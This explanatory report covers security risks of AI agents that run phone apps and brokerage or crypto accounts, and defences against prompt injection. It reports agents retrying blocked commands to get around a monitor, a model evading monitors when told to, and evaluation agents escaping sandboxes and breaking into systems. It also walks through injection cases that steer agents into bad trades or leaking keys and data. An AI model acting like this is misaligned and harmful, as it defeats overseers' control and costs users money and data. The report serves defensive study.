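# Security risks of AI agents that operate phones and trading accounts

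## How an AI agent operates a phone or a trading account

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. Software gives the model information about its surroundings, the model chooses an action, and the software carries it out. The model then receives the result and chooses again. While a chatbot produces text for a person to read, an agent's output goes to other software through functions called tools, which let the agent send a message, order a taxi or sell shares.

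A phone agent operates the apps on its user's phone. A trading agent places orders or moves funds in a brokerage account, an account at a crypto exchange or a crypto wallet. By 2025, some phone makers, including Honor and Vivo, were already selling phones with an agent installed, according to *From Assistants to Adversaries* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In February 2026, Google announced a preview in which its assistant Gemini operates food-delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps on some Samsung and Pixel phones (*The Intelligent OS*). By May, Google was extending the feature to more kinds of app and to foldable phones, watches and cars (Google, 2026). On 27 May, the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect an outside agent to a trading account, according to the comparison site Finder.

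An agent that operates a phone or a trading account can do harm because a stranger's text redirects it or because it gets the task wrong on its own. The examples below follow the loop on a phone and in a brokerage account to show how.

### The loop on a phone

Wu and colleagues studied how nine phone agents work and derived a common sequence from them. In their example, a user asks the agent to send John a WeChat message telling him to be on time for a 3 PM meeting. The agent breaks the request into smaller steps: open WeChat, find John, write the message, and send it. It captures the screen and identifies the text and icons on it, along with their positions. The model receives this description and the goal and picks one action, such as tapping the WeChat icon, which the software performs. The agent then captures the screen again, and the model checks whether the tap had the intended effect.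 If WeChat is open, the agent next searches for John.

According to *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the loop stops when the model marks the task complete, an unrecoverable error occurs, or the loop reaches a maximum number of rounds.

Wu and colleagues found that phone makers' own assistants tend to use the model only to interpret the request and then follow a fixed script, which is more predictable. Other agents call the model at every step, so they can handle an app for which nobody has written a script. However, the model then reads a fresh screen before each choice, and its input includes any message previews, advertisements or product reviews on that screen as well as the buttons.

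### Three ways to see and act

The most general method is to take screenshots and simulate taps, which requires no work from the app's developer. In the agents that Zhang and colleagues studied, software draws numbered boxes around the buttons and text fields on the screenshot, the model outputs a number and an action, and the software converts them into a touch at the right coordinates. Many research agents run on a computer and send these touches through Android's debugging interface, which is meant for testing apps. An assistant from the phone's maker can instead create touches inside the operating system. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini opens the app in a virtual phone on the device and works there in the background, while the user can watch, stop it or take over.

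Android also has an accessibility service, a facility for disabled users that lets one app, such as a screen reader, read and operate the screens of others. The service can take screenshots, perform gestures and supply the screen's contents as a tree of elements, so the model doesn't have to interpret a picture. Google's developer reference, *AccessibilityService*, warns that the tree may be out of date because a window can change at any moment. An agent that works from a stale tree may try to press a button that has moved. Only the user can switch on an accessibility service, in the phone's settings. The same page says that such services should only assist users with disabilities, but six of the nine agents in Wu and colleagues' study nevertheless used the accessibility service to act.

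The remaining method does not use the screen. A developer declares a function, such as "create a note", and Android keeps an index of the functions that the phone's apps have declared. The agent looks up their descriptions, picks one and fills in the details, and the app carries it out. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, the system needs Android 16 or later, and Android lets only authorized system assistants call the functions of other apps. The developer decides in advance what an agent can do through this method. If an app exposes only a function for adding to a shopping list, the agent can use only that function, whereas an agent that controls the screen can in principle press any button the user could. But this method works only with apps whose developers have written such functions, which is the reason Google gives for also building screen automation.

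### What Android keeps apart

The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* describes how Android gives each app its own user ID and runs it in its own process. The kernel (the core of the operating system) enforces this separation and blocks an app from reading another app's data or dialing the phone without permission. A malicious game therefore cannot normally open the user's bank records.

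An agent that works across apps moves information between apps that the sandbox keeps separate. One of Google's examples for AppFunctions is a request to find the noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The agent searches one app, reads the result and writes to another. The sandbox remains intact, but the text of an email has determined what happens in a different app. The email's sender, who has no permission to change the shopping list, can affect it through an agent that does.

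Zhang and colleagues also object that agents relying on the debugging interface or the accessibility service turn channels meant for testing and assistance into permanent control channels. Other apps on the phone may be able to intercept or misuse these channels. Their evidence comes from five open-source agents that run on a computer attached to the phone, so it does not apply to exposed functions, where Android checks the caller's permission. Text moves from app to app under all three methods.

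### The loop in a brokerage account

A hypothetical customer, Helen, puts $5,000 into a dedicated account, which is funded separately and is the only account her agent may trade in. The money is in a handful of stocks, with about $2,000 in the largest. She asks the agent to read the day's news and reduce her largest holding.

An agent can reach a broker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for services to offer tools and data to agents. The broker runs a server that lists and describes its tools. The model chooses a tool and supplies the input values, and the server runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text.

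Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* gives an early list of ten such tools, and Helen's request would use most of them. The agent retrieves her positions and finds the largest. It looks for news about the company, probably through a web search separate from the broker. The model decides from what it has read to sell a quarter of the shares. The agent then fetches the current price, simulates the order, reads any warnings, places the order and checks whether it went through. Two of the ten tools place or cancel orders, and the other eight only return information for the model to read.

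Whether Helen sees the order before it goes out depends on her agent's software and her instructions to the agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification describes tools as "model-controlled", which means the model can find and use them on its own initiative. The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, but it does not require applications to ask for approval or specify how they should ask.

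An agent may also be able to view many more accounts than it can trade in. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can see the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's accounts at the firm, but can trade in only one.

### Exchange keys, wallets and what can be undone

Crypto exchanges commonly let a customer give a program access to her account with a key, a long secret string that she creates in her account settings. She can usually choose whether the key lets the program read balances, trade, or withdraw coins to an outside address. A program whose key permits trading but not withdrawals can't send coins out of the account, but it can still lose money on bad trades. Anyone who copies the key can do whatever it permits, unless the exchange adds further checks.

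When a user controls her own wallet, transfers don't go through a company. The wallet holds a private key that signs transfers, and the network accepts any valid transfer with the right signature. An agent that has this key, or has access to a tool that signs with it, can therefore send everything in the wallet to any address unless the wallet's software sets a limit.

These arrangements differ most when something has gone wrong. Helen can cancel a stock order until it fills. After that the sale normally stands, but the proceeds are in her account and she can buy the shares back at the current price. Her broker knows who she is and keeps a record of the order, and Robinhood (2026) promises that if a trade is disputed, its staff will compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did. A blockchain transfer has none of these protections. Once the network has confirmed it, no operator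 can reverse it, and the coins come back only if the recipient returns them or if they pass through an exchange or issuer that is able and willing to freeze them in time. A bad trade in a widely held stock typically costs only the change in price before it is reversed, whereas a bad transfer costs the whole sum unless the coins are recovered.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions from someone other than its user or operator. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the model himself, as when a visitor persuades a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's instructions. Early research assumed that the attacker was the person typing.

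*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in content that the model reads while it works, such as a web page or an email. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's device or account, only a place to leave text where the model is likely to read it. Greshake and colleagues showed such attacks working against Bing's chat assistant, which ran on GPT-4, and against code-completion tools. They compared reading untrusted text to running a stranger's program. For agents, the indirect form matters most because a user like Helen has no wish to attack her own account.

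The weakness comes from how a language model processes text. The model receives a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next one. Helen's request, the operator's standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the full text of a news article all enter the same sequence. Developers place markers between these parts and train models to give some parts more authority than others. But the markers are also tokens, and the model learned to follow them from examples. No mechanism inside the model guarantees that it will treat a sentence in the article only as information, and not as an instruction.

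SQL injection is a similar-looking attack on databases. An attacker types a database command into a form that expects a name or an address, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database can't treat data as a command. David C argues that language models may have no equivalent fix, because they don't separate instructions from data internally. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can get it to use powers the outsider lacks.

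Helen wants the news to affect the sale, so telling the model to ignore the news would not work. If an article reports that the company's auditor has resigned, the agent should act differently. The model has to use the article as information while still making the decision itself. This requires judging what the text means, and a model can get that wrong. David C's argument is based on how the models work, not on counts of attacks, so it establishes only that there is no guarantee a model will resist injected text. How often injected text succeeds in practice has to be measured, and the rate can differ between models.

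### Hijacks and unintended actions

A stranger could hijack Helen's agent by writing text into one of the articles for any agent that might read it. The text could make the agent sell her largest holding and buy an obscure stock that the stranger wants to sell. Even if every article is honest, the agent could take an unintended action, which is one that Helen did not want and that nobody but the agent caused. For example, the agent can see all her accounts and might decide that her largest holding is a fund in her retirement savings. It cannot trade there, so it might sell the few shares of the same fund that she keeps in the dedicated account.

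A user may not be able to tell from the result alone whether the agent made a mistake or an attacker manipulated it. Google's help page for Gemini treats these two risks separately but lists an order the user never approved under both. Among the agent's own mistakes, it also includes tapping the wrong button, adding the wrong quantity and reporting a task as finished when it is not. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, similarly fears that trading agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended, both of which can happen without an attacker.

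Whether an unwanted action comes from an attack or a mistake determines which safeguards will help. A filter that catches malicious text won't help when the agent misreads an honest request, while a limit on order size restrains the agent in both cases. Mistakes also have unplanned effects, some of them harmless, whereas an attacker chooses an outcome that benefits him and can revise his text and try again if it fails.

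People who build, study and regulate these agents hold four main views on what would make them safe enough. Some expect that better training, along with filters on what the model reads, can make successful injections rare enough to accept. Others assume that some injected text will always get through, so they build software around the model to limit what a deceived agent can do. A third group wants the user to approve important actions in advance and to limit possible losses to what she has put in a dedicated account. A fourth group would let only authorized agents operate other companies' apps, through channels that the phone's maker or the app's developer controls.

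## The case for training and filtering models to resist injection

The large AI laboratories put most of their defence in the model itself and in the filters around it. They stack several measures so that injected text that gets past one may still be stopped by the next. Google calls this "defense-in-depth" and includes adversarial training, model hardening and red-teaming. Boris Cherny of Anthropic went further when the company released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In a post reproduced in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, he wrote that a well-trained model, probes that look for injection and an automatic check on actions together reduce the success rate of attacks to "~0".

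### How the layers work

Adversarial training means training a model on simulated attacks. The developer sets up a practice task, such as summarising an inbox, and an attacker, usually another language model, injects text into one of the emails. A grader checks how the model handles the task, and training makes behaviour that resisted the attack more likely. OpenAI calls its attacker GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the company trained it through self-play, rewarding it for successful attacks. As the defending model improves, the attacker has to find new weaknesses to keep being rewarded.

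The grader also has to check that the model finished the user's task. A model that learned to ignore everything it read would resist every injection, but it would be no use to Helen. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company accordingly describes its aim as stronger resistance to malicious instructions together with the ability to complete legitimate tasks. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.)

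Developers also train the model to rank instructions by their source, which OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy. The operator's standing instructions rank above the user's request, and text from a web page, message or tool has no authority. Developers train the model on many cases in which these sources conflict and reward it for following the higher one. Resistance to indirect injection seems harder to learn. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. A likely reason is that the agent still needs the rest of the page or email containing an indirect attack, whereas a user's attempt to overrule the operator appears in a clearly marked part of the input.

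A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that estimates how likely a text is to contain an injection. The agent's software passes it each incoming page or email and steps in when the estimate exceeds a threshold. According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, Gemini may then warn the user, leave the suspicious content out of its answer, or not use the content at all. One malicious email can therefore stop Gemini from summarising a whole batch. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages. The probes that Cherny mentions do a similar job, but they read the internal activity of the agent's model as it processes the text.

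The classifier has to recognise an attack from its wording, which is easy to change. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. A classifier trained on varied examples should do better than a list of phrases, but an attacker who can test text against it can keep revising the text to evade it.

Monitors check what the agent is about to do. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside a preset boundary. If it judges a command unsafe, it blocks the command and tells the agent not to try anything similar. A monitor on Helen's account could detect that the agent was about to buy an obscure stock when she had asked it to reduce a holding, however the injected text was worded. It could also catch some of the agent's own mistakes.

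This works only if the agent does not try to get around the block. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying much the same command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment, meaning the model's own disposition to behave as intended, as the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer. OpenAI also admits that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. An attacker who had hijacked an agent could give it the same instruction.

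Red-teaming, in which people or automated attackers look for new ways to break the system, keeps these layers up to date. Developers use successful attacks to train the next model and the next classifier. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests Gemini in the situation that matters for agents, where the model can reach a user's data through tools and must also read untrusted text. The security firm Gray Swan runs public competitions for attackers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes, report on one of these competitions. New attacks are needed because older tests can become too easy to be informative. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models' scores are nearly perfect.

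### What the laboratories report

The scores below come from the developers, who chose what to publish and ran many of the tests themselves. Gray Swan supplied the main outside benchmark, which measures whether text in untrusted content can cause an agent to take harmful actions such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments.

Anthropic's newest figures in the table are for Opus 5. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the Gray Swan results from the model's system card, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the browser result. VentureBeat reported the scores of two earlier models, and Anthropic published the scores for its Chrome extension. If a row does not mention safeguards, the source does not specify whether they were on.

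| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Average per attack | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 8.5% with safeguards | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan | 1 and 15 | 0.2% and 2.0% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not specified | 0% | The Decoder |
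| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser, 129 scenarios | Average per attempt | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a screen | 1 | 17.8% without safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 200 | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Chrome extension, adaptive attacker | 100 per environment, averaged per attack | 8.0% without safeguards, 1.4% with | Anthropic |

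Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the outside injection benchmark. Its attack success rate should therefore be lower than Opus 5's, if the benchmark has not changed.

These scores depend heavily on the number of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's Gray Swan results as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. The formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The real figures rise more slowly, which suggests that some scenarios resisted nearly every attack while others failed early. An attacker can exploit this by finding the weak scenarios and concentrating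 on them.

Filters account for much of the progress against injection in browsers. In Anthropic's Chrome test, the original safeguards lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. The improved safeguards also cut the rate for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 13.8% to 1.9%, a larger drop than switching to Opus 4.5 without safeguards would have achieved. Safeguards may not work as well outside browsers. When Opus 4.6 operated a screen, the closest of these tests to what a phone agent does, more than half of the attacks still succeeded within 200 attempts with safeguards on.

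OpenAI's two results for Astra also show different amounts of improvement. On OpenAI's own automated test, the failure rate fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21%, about eighteenfold. On Gray Swan's attacks, the failure rate within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about threefold, and OpenAI gives no score for Astra on that test without safeguards. The tests differ in content and scoring, but part of the gap may arise because OpenAI trains the model against GPT-Red and then uses GPT-Red to test it. The result was more favourable in a third test, for which OpenAI built a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none, although Astra engaged with the board in 27%.

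Scores from different companies are not directly comparable. On a Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic's card gives GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 20.0% within 15 attempts, while OpenAI's gives 27.0%, so the attacks or the set-up must have differed. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% therefore do not show that Astra is four times easier to hijack. The order of models can also change with the test. The GPT-5.6 variants Terra and Luna did slightly better than Sol on OpenAI's indirect attacks but worse on Gray Swan's.

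Opus 5 had no failures in 129 scenarios, which is impressive. But if those were a random sample of the scenarios an agent meets on the web, it could still fail in about 2% of all such scenarios. None of the scores in the table come from a phone or a live brokerage account.

Google's recent documents are less specific. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) calls Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family to date. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* announces new injection safeguards for when Gemini acts on a phone, similar to those in Chrome, but gives no scores. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers severe risks in four areas, including cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, but prompt injection is not one of them. This lack of detail matters more for phones than for most other uses because Google makes both Android and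 the assistant that operates its apps.

### Why the laboratories favour this defence

The best argument for this approach is that it keeps agents useful. Helen's request requires the agent to read text by strangers and then trade. Barring the agent from trading after it reads such text would protect her from a planted article, but it would also prevent the agent from doing the task. The same problem arises with the recipe in Lisa's email. A model that can tell information from orders can read such text and still carry out the user's request.

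Training and filtering also work with any app. A model that can ignore injected text keeps that ability in every app it uses, including those whose developers have never thought about agents. Limits set in software outside the model require someone to decide what an agent may do for each app and action. This is a lot of work for a phone with a hundred apps that change every few weeks, and most of the people who would have to do it have little reason to.

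Laboratories can also update these defenses quickly. When a laboratory changes a classifier or a model on its own servers, every agent that uses it gets the change without an update to the phone, as when Google updated its classifiers after an attack that came through notifications. The improvement in Anthropic's Chrome safeguards shows how much a filter can improve while the model stays the same.

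But agents that share a model also share its weaknesses, so an injection that works on one copy will probably work on many others. An attacker can test it on his own account before using it on anyone else's. The protection also depends on which model an agent runs. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol, another of OpenAI's new models, resists 97.13% of indirect attacks, against 99.79% for Astra. If this second-hand figure is right and the tests match, GPT-6 Sol fails about fourteen times as often as Astra. A user who picks an agent for its price may never learn which model it runs.

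### Whether injection can ever be solved

The laboratories do not claim to have a complete solution. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic treats it as an open research problem in the same post that reports the gains in Chrome. Google describes its coming Android safeguards only as "another layer of security". In a public statement quoted by Willison (2026), Cherny calls Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and "very hard" to attack successfully. His figure of roughly zero refers to several defences working together in Anthropic's own coding tool, and another company's phone or trading agent may use the same model without them.

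David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is more pessimistic. He thinks it very possible that developers will never eliminate prompt injection, because models do not separate instructions from data. He still recommends measures that make attacks harder, such as marking untrusted text, but he warns buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" injection. He writes that a system may not be a good use for a language model if it cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

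The laboratories and the NCSC largely agree that some attacks will get through, but they disagree about how much to rely on those attacks being rare. A low success rate may be good enough for an agent that can only add noodles to a shopping list. The same rate is much harder to accept for an agent that holds the key to a crypto wallet, because one successful attack can empty the wallet. The laboratory that trains the model usually does not know which kind of agent its customer has built. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can call, and to rely more on ordinary software that limits those tools than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

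## The case for treating the model as untrusted

Many security researchers start from the worst case that David C describes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan and four other institutions, explains their position at length. They want developers to treat the model as an operating system treats an app, as something that may misbehave at any moment and can do only what the surrounding software permits. Better training still helps, because a well-trained model makes fewer bad requests, but security should not depend on training alone.

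The researchers argue for treating the model as untrusted partly because of what happened with image classifiers. Developers tried to make the classifiers resist doctored pictures, and attackers repeatedly found ways past the defences. The researchers see the same thing happening with language models, without attackers having to work much harder. They also prefer written rules because an engineer can check a rule directly, whereas a test covers only the attacks that the testers tried. For example, a rule that stops an agent from paying new recipients applies however an attacker words the text.

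In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls blocking 99% of attacks a failing grade in application security, because attackers will look for the 1% that work. The best models now block more than 99% of single attempts. But if injected text reached a million agents and worked on 0.2% of them, it would hijack 2,000.

A reference monitor is the software that enforces the rules. It checks each action the agent requests against a written policy and permits or rejects it, whether the request results from an attack or the agent's own mistake.

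### Three mechanisms from older systems

The researchers propose combining three mechanisms that computers already use against untrustworthy programs. The most direct is to separate instructions from data. Processors can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so that data from a stranger can't run as a program. Language models have no such barrier, and the researchers conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past a separation the model has only learned. An agent also sometimes needs to follow instructions in the data it reads, such as a manual for a tool.

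Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Android does this when an app asks for access to the camera or contacts. The method suits apps because an app does much the same thing every day, but an agent's tasks vary. Helen may ask her agent to sell shares on Monday and only to summarise her positions on Tuesday, when it should not be able to sell. The system therefore has to turn each request into a precise set of permissions, which the researchers regard as an open problem. If a language model writes the permissions, nobody can guarantee that they match what Helen meant. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, also separates access from authority, since a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it may do there.

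Information-flow control governs what happens to data after the agent has obtained it. The software labels each piece of data and keeps the labels attached as the program copies or combines it. *SPA* (2026) applies this method to agents and distinguishes confidentiality (how sensitive the data is) from integrity (how far to trust it). Helen's balance is sensitive and reliable, while a stranger's news article is neither. The software can prevent the balance from going to a stranger and the article from determining an action that requires reliable inputs. Permissions alone can't do this. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an attacker can make it send secrets in an email that looks ordinary.

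*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports its case with eleven attacks on real products. It classifies all eleven as exploiting a failure to control information flow, and at least six as exploiting excessive permissions. In one, text in an untrusted document or website got into the memory that ChatGPT keeps about its user. The Mac app trusted that memory and sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. In another, text hidden in a code file led Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to read secret keys and send them out through a command that needed no approval. Working information-flow control would have stopped both attacks, because private data was going to an unknown server. But the paper diagnoses these attacks after they happened, which is easier than writing a policy that anticipates them.

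The software boundary can fail too. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations escaped the sandboxes meant to isolate them. They used a shared service for downloading software packages to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outsider directed them. The researchers blame an incomplete boundary. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct connections, but the package service would make connections for them. That diagnosis is fair, but the incident also shows that a leading laboratory can overlook such a gap. A phone has many shared services, such as notifications, files and the clipboard, and a monitor would have to cover them all.

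### How CaMeL works

CaMeL is an agent design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025 in a Google DeepMind paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It develops a proposal that Willison made in 2023 to divide an agent between two models. A privileged model plans the task but never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. In outline, CaMeL handles a request in five steps:

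1. The privileged model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. From these alone it writes a complete program, in a restricted form of Python.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program. When a tool returns an email or a web page, the interpreter stores it in a variable, and the privileged model never sees the contents.
3. If the program needs a detail from that text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which must answer in a set form, such as an email address.
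4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value that the program derives from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the inputs against the policy for that tool. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

The labels fix a weakness in Willison's original proposal. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document Bob requested at their last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but he can get the quarantined model to return his own address instead of Bob's. The unchanged plan then sends the attacker the document. With labels, the interpreter can trace the address to the notes, and the policy for sending email can require a known recipient or the user's approval.

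*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's central guarantee as control-flow integrity. Trusted information, such as the user's request and the tool descriptions, determines every sequence of tool calls the agent could make. If the plan contains a choice between two steps, untrusted text may affect which one the agent takes, but it can't add a step to the plan.

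### Helen's order under CaMeL

Helen asks her agent to read the day's news and reduce her largest holding. The privileged model might write this plan:

1. Get the positions in the dedicated account.
2. Find the position with the highest value.
3. Search for the day's news about that company.
4. Have the quarantined model read the articles and answer either "a quarter" or "a half".
5. Get the price, simulate the order and sell that fraction of the holding.

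The interpreter labels the share's name as trusted because it comes from the broker's records, and the fraction as untrusted because it depends on the news. A sensible policy for placing orders would require the share and the direction of the trade to come from Helen or the broker, and let untrusted text affect the amount only up to a limit.

Suppose a stranger has planted text in one article to make agents buy an obscure stock or transfer money. The privileged model never reads that text. The quarantined model does and may follow its instructions, but the interpreter accepts only "a quarter" or "a half" from it. The plan has no step for buying or transferring, so neither can happen. At worst, Helen sells $1,000 of her $2,000 holding instead of the $500 she would have sold based on honest news.

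Helen has less protection if she asks the agent to sell whichever holding has the worst news. The quarantined model then has to pick the share, and a planted article can make it pick a sound company. The agent then sells the wrong shares while following its plan exactly. A policy could block sales where untrusted text determines the share, but then the agent couldn't do what Helen asked. The policy could instead limit the choice to shares she already owns, or require her to confirm it.

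If Helen tells the agent to make whatever trades a newsletter recommends, the plan comes from the newsletter, which is untrusted text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes such tasks as a fundamental limitation of designs that separate planning from reading.

CaMeL protects less against the agent's own mistakes. If the privileged model takes "largest holding" to mean the largest across all of Helen's accounts, the interpreter will run the wrong plan unless a policy forbids the order. However, the whole plan exists before anything runs, so Helen or another program could inspect it first.

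*SPA* criticises CaMeL because its guarantees require correct and complete policies for each tool. In a passage that Willison quotes, CaMeL's developers concede that users have to specify and maintain these policies, and that balancing security against user fatigue is hard. A broker could write policies for its ten tools once and apply them to every customer, but nobody is in a similar position to write them for all the apps on a phone.

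### CaMeL in tests

The usual test for such defences is AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in four simulated settings: office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking. In the banking setting, the agent can read the user's balance and send payments. CaMeL's developers claimed that their design "effectively solves" the benchmark.

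Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with newer models on a modified AgentDojo, in which a coordinating agent hands parts of each task to specialised agents. They paired every task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, which gave 949 attacks per model. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
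| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the average improvement comes from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, so this test can't show whether CaMeL would benefit it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's score as general robustness, since adaptive attackers in large competitions have successfully attacked every leading model tested. The argument for adding CaMeL to a strong model is therefore that its guarantee also covers attacks nobody has tried yet. But the guarantee tested here only covers actions an attacker tries to add to the plan. CaMeL ran without any policies, so nothing in these runs would have stopped an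 attacker from changing an address or an amount in a step already in the plan.

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all succeeded where one agent passed work to another. In one case, the coordinating agent copied text from a website into its message to the Slack agent, which treated the whole message as instructions from its user. In the extended version of CaMeL, agents send each other instructions and data through separate channels, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instructions. If phone assistants begin handing tasks to agents run by banks or brokers, the same kind of attack could succeed at the handover even if each company protects its own agent properly.

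CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of professional work, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Extending CaMeL across agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest two. This is partly because the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before any output exists, so developers must document exactly what each tool returns. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some features of Python make the plans hard to analyse, and proposes a simpler language built for security.

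### Two rules of thumb

Developers who don't want to build an interpreter can restrict what an agent combines. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) recommends a paper by researchers at IBM, ETH Zurich, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. The paper's designs deliberately prevent an agent from taking on arbitrary tasks. Developers can use two simpler rules to decide which agents need such restrictions.

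In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts this idea by limiting an agent to at most two of three abilities within a session: processing untrustworthy input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should act only with a person's approval or another reliable check.

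A general phone agent meets all of Willison's conditions as soon as its user switches it on. It can read her private messages, some of which come from strangers, and it can send messages itself. Any change that breaks the combination removes something she may want:

- The agent could read only messages from people she trusts, although an attacker may have taken over a friend's account.
- It could work without access to her private apps, which is enough to look up a restaurant but not to pay the bill.
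- It could draft messages and leave her to send them.

Meta's rule gives the same answer here and also covers harmful actions that send no data anywhere, such as deleting her photos.

The two rules can lead to different conclusions about Helen's trading agent. Suppose it gets its news from a feed inside the broker's service and can't contact anything else. It has private data and reads strangers' text, but it has no obvious way to send the data out, so Willison's combination is incomplete. A planted article could still make it buy an obscure stock. Willison's rule doesn't cover this attack because the rule is about data theft, and the attack takes her money. Meta's rule does cover it, because it also counts actions that change something, such as placing an order.

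To satisfy Meta's rule, Helen could stop the agent from reading news, let it trade only pretend money, or have it recommend trades for her to approve. Meta uses approval in its own example, a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details but needs a person to confirm each booking or payment. Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session, such as by browsing the web and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This would not help Helen, because she wants the agent to trade after it reads the news.

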